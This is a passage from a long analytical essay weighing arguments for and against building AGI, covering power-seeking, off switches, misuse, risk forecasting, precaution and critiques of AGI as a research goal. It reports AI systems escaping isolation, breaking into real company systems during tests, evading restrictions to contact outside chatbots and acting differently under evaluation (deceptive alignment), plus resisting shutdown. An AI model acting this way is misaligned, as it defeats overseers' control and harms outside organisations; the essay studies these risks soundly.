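Researchers also disagree about whether AGI would have goals at all. One argument for goals is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes, a trader could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left. According to this argument, an advanced system would not be so easy to exploit, so it would have consistent preferences and act as though it was maximising something. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have disputed this,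 partly because avoiding exploitation does not lead so directly to maximising anything. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind and would be wise to do so. Carlsmith replies that systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated work, so developers will make them on purpose, or training will produce them because they score well.

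Bengio argues that catastrophe could come about more directly. A few people would welcome machines taking over, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity, and one of them could give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

### Whether AGI could overcome resistance

Bales and colleagues describe three ways for AI systems to gain more power than people could take back. First, the systems could become far better than anyone at strategy or weapons research. Second, they could become very numerous. Copying a large model costs much less than training it, and Bengio expects that a single trained system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies working without a break. Third, people could hand power over to the systems, which Bengio and colleagues think competition could force them to do. A company or army that pays people to check every AI decision may lose to one that doesn't.

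The first way usually relies on the singularity hypothesis, which holds that once AI can do AI research, each system will help design a better one until their ability far exceeds the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers based his version on a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In symbols, C = a × I, where C is the design capacity, I is the intelligence available and a is a positive constant.

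David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorems, thinks Chalmers gives too little reason to believe this. The alternative is diminishing returns. If each system designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 25 rounds the newest system is nearly eleven times as capable as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never gets 22% above where it started, however many rounds there are. Thorstad also argues on empirical grounds that the rapid progress of recent years should soon level off.

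Bales and colleagues add the objection that the formula multiplies intelligence by a number, which makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity like weight. If we can only rank systems, as finishing positions rank runners, "10% more intelligent" has no meaning.

They agree with Thorstad that the thesis needs more evidence, but they find it less far-fetched than it first appears. It only has to hold for enough rounds of improvement to take AI well beyond human ability. It also allows for slow and indirect gains, such as an AI giving human engineers an idea that takes years of trial and error to produce results. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, which seems right to me. But Thorstad's objection applies only to explosive growth, and AI could be dangerous without it, for example if there were a million copies of a human-level system or if an army had already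 handed control of its drones to AI.

### Whether people could switch it off

The most common objection is that people could turn the machine off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as a series of checkpoints at which people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, give it weapons, automate the whole economy and, finally, shut the system down. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors similarly argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive. They also argued that taking over would require a fully automated economy,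 which was a long way off and which people could refuse to create.

The reply is that the later checkpoints are no use against a superintelligence. It could copy itself to many places, hack into systems, earn money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. It would also expect an attempt to switch it off. This is persuasive for a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, but largely because Swoboda and colleagues define the machine that way. An AGI no better than a capable professional might make mistakes, need scarce hardware and leave traces, so the off switch is a serious safeguard against it.

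An off switch works only if people use it in time. A system that would lose its chance by misbehaving early has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist, which is known as deceptive alignment. Tests might not catch this. Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced system could act differently under evaluation, and that existing tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. Researchers are also studying how to build AI that will not resist being shut down or modified, which would be unnecessary if an ordinary off switch were enough. *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews this work under the name of corrigibility.

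That leaves the first checkpoint, where Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". This is an odd objection to the argument from catastrophe, because it is the argument's conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that to follow the advice, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and everyone capable of building one would have to hold back.

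### The moral premise

The sixth premise is that if there is a real chance of catastrophe but nobody can reliably estimate it, the uncertainty counts against building AGI. Bengio bases this view on the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

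The *Science* paper applies this argument by placing the burden of proof on developers of the most powerful systems. They would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays within limits set by government, supported by evidence and falsifiable claims. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. The rule does not require proof of zero risk, and systems with limited abilities could satisfy it more easily, so it would not restrict most tool AI.

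Critics compare the moral premise to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. They object that with stakes that large, even a tiny probability could justify any sacrifice. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He adds that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. His reply is fair as long as the five empirical premises support a probability well above zero, so the argument depends on them as well as on the moral premise.

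A better objection is that delay also harms people. In Jones's model, risks of several per cent are worth taking if the gains are large enough. But Jones asks what risk a society should choose for itself, whereas a company that builds AGI would be choosing for eight billion people without asking most of them. Plenty of people accept a dangerous operation but would be appalled if a surgeon performed it without their consent, even at the same odds.

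### Deliberate misuse

Catastrophe could also come from an AGI that does exactly what its user wants. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this misuse, as opposed to misalignment. The argument from misuse doesn't depend on the second or third premise. Successful alignment could even increase the risk, since an obedient AGI would be more useful to a terrorist.

Swoboda and colleagues give two reasons to think AI makes mass killing easier. It could help create worse weapons, and it could give expert knowledge to people who lack it. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a system for designing medicines and found that it could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Bengio adds that defenders may not keep up, because an attacker can prepare a biological weapon in secret and the defenders then have to find a cure. He therefore doubts that if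 everyone had an AGI, the good ones would beat the bad ones.

He is equally worried about governments and companies. He writes that even if somebody worked out how to control a superintelligence, no institutions would exist to stop its owners from using it to destroy democracy or dominate other countries. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and an obedient AGI could replace many of them.

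The weapons case is weaker than it first looks as an argument against AGI in particular. The system in the 2022 experiment was a narrow scientific tool, the kind of AI that opponents of AGI prefer. The experiment supports controls on dangerous abilities in any AI system. The dictator case depends much more on generality, because replacing an entire civil service takes a machine that can do most of its jobs.

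### What has happened to the premises since 2024

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly and that had begun as early as April.

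The claim that people can build AGI is more plausible now than it was in 2024, whether or not one thinks they already have. Bengio named planning and consistent reasoning as the gaps, and GPT-6 Astra's results in research mathematics and computer use suggest that both have narrowed a great deal.

The incidents are direct evidence that AI systems can pursue things their developers did not intend. In METR's account, the July attack resembles the boat race because a scored task led to behaviour the designers had not wanted, but this time the damage was outside the test. However, the agents were already being tested on hacking, so the attack is weaker evidence of how a system would behave on a task such as bookkeeping. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had run simulations with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model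 completed an unrequested attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison does not separate inclination from ability, since a weaker model may attempt attacks as often but complete fewer.

The evidence for instrumental convergence is mixed. If METR is right about the motive, hundreds of agents attacked a company only to satisfy their curiosity about a scoring system, with no urge to dominate anyone. That fits the standard reply to LeCun. But the premise also says that systems will try to preserve themselves and build up lasting power, and this motive is very different from either.

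AI has so far kept improving, without either the levelling-off that Thorstad expected or an explosion. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI ability, found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. AI also seems to have begun contributing to its own development. Anthropic says its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A break-in at one company does not show that AI could overcome everyone's resistance, although the fact that 700 agents joined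 one attack makes the worry about numbers less abstract.

The attack on Hugging Face raises doubts about whether people would correct the problem in time. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. In September, OpenAI also stopped a training run after an agent got round its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. People could still step in, but in July they did so a week after the attack had ended, and against agents that were apparently trying to understand a test rather than to survive.

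## What makes the case speculative, on both sides

A claim about AGI is speculative when it concerns something that does not yet exist and rests on argument or extrapolation instead of observed cases. Nearly every claim in the arguments from benefits and from catastrophe is speculative in this sense. People often use the word to dismiss a claim, but speculative claims can be true, and some have much better support than others. Roughly from strongest to weakest, the kinds of support are:

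- Observed cases. Insurers know how often drivers crash because so many already have.
- Experiments on present systems. Researchers train a system, change its surroundings and see what it does, as they did with the apple collector.
- Extrapolated trends. Somebody plots how a quantity has grown and extends the line.
- Analogy. Something similar happened before, so this may go the same way.
- Argument from principles. The theorem prover that avoids being switched off is an example.

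The order is only rough, since a long and steady trend may be better evidence than an experiment on a toy. Here are two claims from the case for AGI and two from the case against it:

| Claim | Best support so far | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would fit 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten | AlphaFold, then an argument about which obstacles intelligence can remove | An AI doing a biologist's whole job |
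| AGI would raise economic growth to 10% a year | A trend in computing hardware and an economic model | An economy that runs without human workers |
| AGI might pursue aims its developers did not intend | Experiments, and the break-ins of 2026 | How an AGI trained with better methods would behave |
| AGI could overpower humanity | An analogy with humans and other species, and argument from principles | An AI system with power that people could not take back |

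The growth claim depends heavily on which trend one extends. Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. On that record, AI may be only the latest invention that keeps growth from slowing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead extend the trend in computing power, which has grown by 20 to 30% a year. They expect the economy to approach that rate once machines can do every valuable task better than people. Which trend to extend depends on whether any essential work would still need a person, and that cannot be determined from past growth figures.

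The best-supported claim in the table belongs to the case against AGI, because researchers have observed trained systems pursuing the wrong goal. But the last steps from that finding to human extinction rest on analogy and argument, as do the last steps from AlphaFold to a 150-year lifespan. Jones notes that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same world where it raises living standards enormously. Doubts about whether AI could cause extinction are therefore generally also reasons to doubt the promised cures.

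Some computer scientists thought it was too early to work on the danger. Michael Littman compared such work to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars", in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. They reply that people can prepare for things they cannot predict, and that AI already exists and can be studied. This is a good answer for unintended aims, which researchers can test in present systems. It is less convincing for restraining a superintelligence, since none exists to test.

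### Whether anyone can put a number on the risk

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. They accept that such forecasts may be useful to academics or companies. But they argue that a government has to justify its policies to the people those policies burden, and that no existing method of estimating the risk provides that justification.

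The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps answer the two main questions, which are whether people can build superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it.

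A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists of technological progress or of how governments will handle it. Some researchers estimate how much computing AGI would need by assuming it must match the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

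Estimates of the extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars) gave 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

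Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records do not reveal their skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. Their forecasts differ only slightly, and only on very unlikely events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from their overall scores which forecaster is better using the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common measure.

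The problem is less serious than this suggests, because an evaluator can score rare events separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%, so a habit of exaggerating small risks would begin to show. The lack of a reference class is a harder problem, because a good record on 300 unlikely wars and bank failures would not be much evidence of skill at predicting what a superintelligence will do.

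Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic rule encourages high guesses too, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof.

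They conclude that governments should choose policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, and should reject restrictions on AI development. Their argument supports the first recommendation much better than the second. They say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but a reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

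A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended the use of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. They do, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, and the dispute is about whether accuracy on those carries over to forecasts of extinction. The leading forecasters Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already conceded much of the difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, writing that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

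In 2025, the two Princeton researchers set out a broader view of AI as "normal technology". They compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. Jones partly supports their account of the history, saying that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. He adds that an effect can be just as large if it takes 30 years instead of five.

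Growiec and Prettner argue that gradual change stops being a good model once AI does research itself, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with electricity. Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that does damage before anyone adopts it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

### Eight weeks of argument

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two camps disagreed so much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in spring 2023 that brought together 22 people from opposite sides. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective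 altruism community. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median forecasts hardly moved:

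| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's shift was not all due to the debate. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Opponents in such projects often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

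Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence that the two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a 50% fall in population,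 at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer to agreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the two sides by only about 1.2 points on average.

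Part of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that often followed humans' arrival on new continents. Each side thought the other was relying on a long chain of events, but the sceptics were more doubtful of arguments with many steps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this difference was partly built into the debate, because people who predict a break with history have more explaining to do. But another reader noted that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right.

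The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the medians do not show what experts in general believe. The medians still help show how much a decision about AGI depends on the estimate of risk.

### What the two estimates imply

The sceptics' 0.12% is lower than every break-even risk in Jones's table, so in his model a society that accepted their estimate should build AGI. If society accepted the concerned group's 20%, the decision would depend on the benefits. With γ = 2 and faster growth alone, the break-even risk is 4.9% and society should refuse. If AGI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 29% and society should build it. The decision therefore depends as much on a speculative forecast about medicine as on one about extinction. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were considering all AI until 2100, while Jones models a single gamble at the moment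 of adoption.

The estimates matter even more for deciding whether to pause. On the assumptions that include a halved death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to about 19.7%. If the risk is 0.12%, eliminating it would justify a delay of only about two months.

Both estimates of the risk would support substantial spending on safety. Jones uses the standard American figure of $10 million for the value of a life, which makes it worth $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% chance of death. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. By the same arithmetic, the sceptics' 0.12% would justify about 0.6% of GDP, nearly twice the $100 billion a year that Jones says is easy to defend. As he acknowledges, this calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be. Growiec and Prettner also find that society should pay a lot to reduce the risk, even when it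 is low. Safety research is therefore a good candidate for the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor want, which makes sense across a wide range of estimates.

A single probability also does not show how much the forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

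A 25% estimate of catastrophe could come from somebody who has strong evidence and no doubts about it, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against. It could also come from somebody who is 99.6% ignorant and divides the remaining 0.4% in the same proportion. Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. Experts would then give more honest forecasts about AI, but a government would still have to decide what to do about what nobody knows.

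### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle, which Bengio relies on, is meant for this situation. Its best-known version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is fairly modest. A government cannot refuse to act merely because scientists are unsure, but its measures must be cost-effective, and the rule does not specify how much a government must do.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a rule can forbid every option, because doing nothing also has risks. Applied to AGI, the rule would forbid building the system, because it might kill everyone, and forbid not building it, because people might die of diseases it could have cured.

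Limiting the principle to catastrophes that humanity could not recover from removes most of the difficulty, since humanity would survive a delay in finding cures. Some difficulty remains, because an optimist can say that only AGI will save people from some future pandemic. Choosing between two possible catastrophes requires comparing the evidence for them. Experiments support at least the first steps towards losing control of AI, whereas the claim that only AGI could stop a pandemic is just an argument. That favours caution about AGI, though it supports testing and safety research more strongly than a permanent ban.

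The duty of caution that Klotz defends also covers the machines. Their makers would be responsible for giving them the conditions they need to flourish, most urgently if the machines are conscious.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it. The dilemma is worst when AI improves in sudden jumps, because there may be little time between the first clear sign of a danger and the danger itself.

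Governments could agree in advance what evidence would trigger which measures, so that they do not have to start the argument from scratch when a worrying result comes in. They could also pay for better evidence. Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "Nobody has a crystal ball", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, and that public policy should invest in reducing the uncertainty while avoiding the catastrophic cases. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about restricting AI, but they too want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

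### The forecasts that have come due

By late 2026, some predictions from 2024 could be checked. Progress has not levelled off as Thorstad expected. Amodei's suggestion that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 has held up better in mathematics than in open-ended research, where agents still fell short in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence will not end until the 2030s.

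Older forecasts also underestimated AI capability. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that systems later achieved. This is a reason to give less weight to their next forecasts of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to reject their estimates of extinction risk, which depended on other things.

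In the institute's debate, the sceptics already thought that powerful AI was very likely this century, and neither side expected ordinary progress in capability to change its mind much. The sceptics would have become more concerned if they had seen evidence that AI systems seek power in harmful ways or that new lethal technologies were being developed. Progress in alignment research would have done more to reassure the concerned group. A high score in mathematics is evidence that people can build AGI, but a system that accepts correction and one that would resist it could both achieve that score.

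## Objections that do not depend on catastrophe

Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 0.12%, or zero, can still think that nobody should build AGI. The goal may be too vague to guide research, or may carry bad ideas about which people matter. The public never agreed to the project. Even a machine that worked perfectly could give a few people nearly all the power, or could itself be something that people can wrong.

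### A bad goal for research

Some critics argue that AGI is not a useful research goal because people disagree about what it is and why they want it, and so can't tell whether they are getting closer to it or whether getting there would be worthwhile. They also argue that as long as AGI is the field's main goal, it draws money and attention away from better ones. They conclude that researchers should stop aiming at it.

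*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) laid the groundwork for this argument. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that, like "healthy", both describes and evaluates. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to judge which abilities are worth having, even if the definition looks purely technical. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee. A system could pass either test and fail the other. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks, and *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that the DeepMind researchers never explain why, although coffee-making is no harder to measure than many mental tasks.

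Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists attribute this to a single underlying factor called *g*. Critics reply that several different causes could produce the same pattern, and that it is circular to define intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. A high average across many AI tests raises the same doubts.

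In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, including Margaret Mitchell, turned this analysis into advice for researchers. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- Illusion of Consensus. People use the same word and assume they want the same thing. News stories and advertisements often repeat claims about AGI without saying what it would be. Researchers who study privacy or fairness, by contrast, know that they disagree about those terms and argue about them openly.
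- Supercharging Bad Science. Vague goals produce claims that nobody can refute. One group of researchers presented a model's ability to connect objects with a wider scene as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests a human faculty they had not shown the model to have.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality. Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical matter. Proposals to measure "universal intelligence" do this when they ignore the question of which abilities are desirable.
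- Goal Lottery. Luck or money selects a goal that has little merit of its own. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests because high scores bring funding and prestige, even though they are a poor guide to how a system performs in use.
- Generality Debt. Developers call a tool "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The word can mean that a system does many tasks, copes with unfamiliar data or accepts both text and pictures, and most papers do not specify which.
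- Normalized Exclusion. A small group sets the goals for everyone. Image-recognition software from large technology companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after it first came to light.

The last example involves a narrow system, and researchers would pursue high test scores even if nobody talked about AGI. The 2025 paper claims only that AGI makes these problems worse, but it gives more evidence that they exist than that AGI aggravates them. Its strongest argument is about computing power. Current attempts at AGI rely on enormous scale, and even top universities have a fraction of the computers that large companies use. A field that aims at AGI therefore leaves most researchers with little influence over its direction.

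The paper concedes that efforts to define AGI better might succeed, and credits Morris and colleagues with separating several disagreements that earlier definitions had run together. But it gives three reasons for dropping AGI as a goal even if they do. First, people like the goal because it unites the field, whereas the paper favors many specific goals and many ways of pursuing them. Second, the term has a cultural pull that no careful definition can remove, and this pull helps people who want more power or money to promise paradise or threaten doom. Third, if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

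Benefiting human beings is at least as vague a goal as AGI. Andreessen and Bengio would both say they want to do it, and they disagree about nearly everything else. The paper answers that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or other users. These checks work for a particular product, but a whole field cannot use them to decide which products to work on.

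The advice to spread resources among different approaches is more convincing, because a field that concentrates on one idea can easily miss a better one. For decades, most AI researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's systems, while companies invested heavily in hand-written "expert systems".

These objections are only reasons not to aim at AGI. A company that worked on specific goals, such as better programming, planning and medical advice, might still end up with a system that met the charter's definition, and the objections don't settle whether it should stop before that point.

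### Systems with no defined use

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the goal of AGI in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The paper contains two independent arguments, one about engineering and one about history.

The engineering objection is that people should not build powerful systems they cannot test, and that AGI would be such a system. The designer of a bridge knows roughly what traffic and wind it will face, and checks that it can withstand them. But some AGI researchers want what one description calls a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Nobody can list the conditions such a system will face, so nobody can test it against them. According to a paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, undefined systems therefore "cannot be appropriately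 tested for safety".

Gebru and Torres also apply the argument to existing products. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, quotes them as calling current systems built in pursuit of AGI "unscoped and thus unsafe". A company can compare the output of software for translating medical leaflets with the work of good translators, but it cannot foresee that one user of a general chatbot will ask about a child's dose of painkillers and another will paste in an asylum application. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems instead, which is close to the case for tool AI.

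One possible reply is that people already test general-purpose technology. A chip maker does not know what programs its customers will run, but it can check that the chip carries out each instruction correctly. The company that puts the chip in a pacemaker then tests the pacemaker. Similarly, a hospital could test a general AI model on the hospital's own work. The comparison only partly works, because language models lack the exact specification that defines the right answer to every instruction on a chip. And when somebody asks a chatbot for advice at home, no hospital has tested it for that use.

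Companies also test for dangerous abilities instead of trying to list every use. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the first version of OpenAI's scheme. The company tested a model's abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It rated each from low to critical, and the model's overall rating was the highest of the four.

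Häggström, a mathematician, largely agrees with Gebru and Torres about testing, although he thinks the danger of extinction is real and they think such warnings distract from present harms. He argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that users kept discovering new abilities in leading models for months after release. He adds that testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model is not deceiving them, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

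Another answer is to limit the damage a system can do. Developers can restrict its access to other computers and monitor what it does, without having to predict how it will fail. This is sensible, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposedly isolated.

Tests of general systems find faults that developers can fix, so Gebru and Torres overstate their case if they mean that such testing achieves nothing. But nobody can yet certify a general system as an engineer certifies a bridge, which is a reason for caution about both AGI and the general-purpose systems already on sale.

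### Where the goal came from

The historical argument is about seven movements that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people radically. Extropians and cosmists extend this to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

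In a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres traces these ideas to eugenics. The early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some of them then asked why people should stop at improving the species when they could go beyond it, and this idea became transhumanism. Gebru says she was surprised by how direct the link to AGI was. After reading Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and wrote a cosmist manifesto, she concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create post-humans.

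DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. Its evidence includes offensive statements by prominent members, a preoccupation with IQ, and large donations from billionaires sympathetic to these ideas. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the criticism, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not really include Black people.

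The best-known reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay by Ozy Brennan in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan agrees that the label picks out something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI will do much to determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree bitterly but both believe in elections.

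Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without supporting human enhancement. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discuss the acronym on the Bungacast podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), have also argued that each of these movements has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. Even *Unsocial Intelligence*, which is sceptical of AGI, lists Gebru and Torres among critics who risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

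A more basic problem with judging an idea by its origins is that people with bad views can have good ideas. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped pioneer statistical correlation, and scientists still use it despite his other views. If AGI would cure diseases and harm nobody, a shameful origin would not make the cures worse.

History is still relevant in a more limited way. If researchers inherited the goal of AGI without examining it, its popularity is poor evidence that it is a good goal. A record of contempt for disabled people is also a reason to check how AI systems treat them, which requires examining the systems themselves.

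Some of the worst harms that Gebru describes can be condemned without relying on the historical argument. Kenyan workers filtered disturbing output for ChatGPT, and one told *The Wall Street Journal* that five months of this left him in such a state that he lost his family. OpenAI should answer for that whatever its executives think about transhumanism, and a company that cared only about keeping costs down might have done the same.

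The history also does not show whether AGI should be built. Yudkowsky, who made one of the best-known calls to stop, belongs to the same bundle of movements as Andreessen. If the movements' suspect origins discredit the wish to build AGI, they equally discredit Yudkowsky's call to stop.

### Consent

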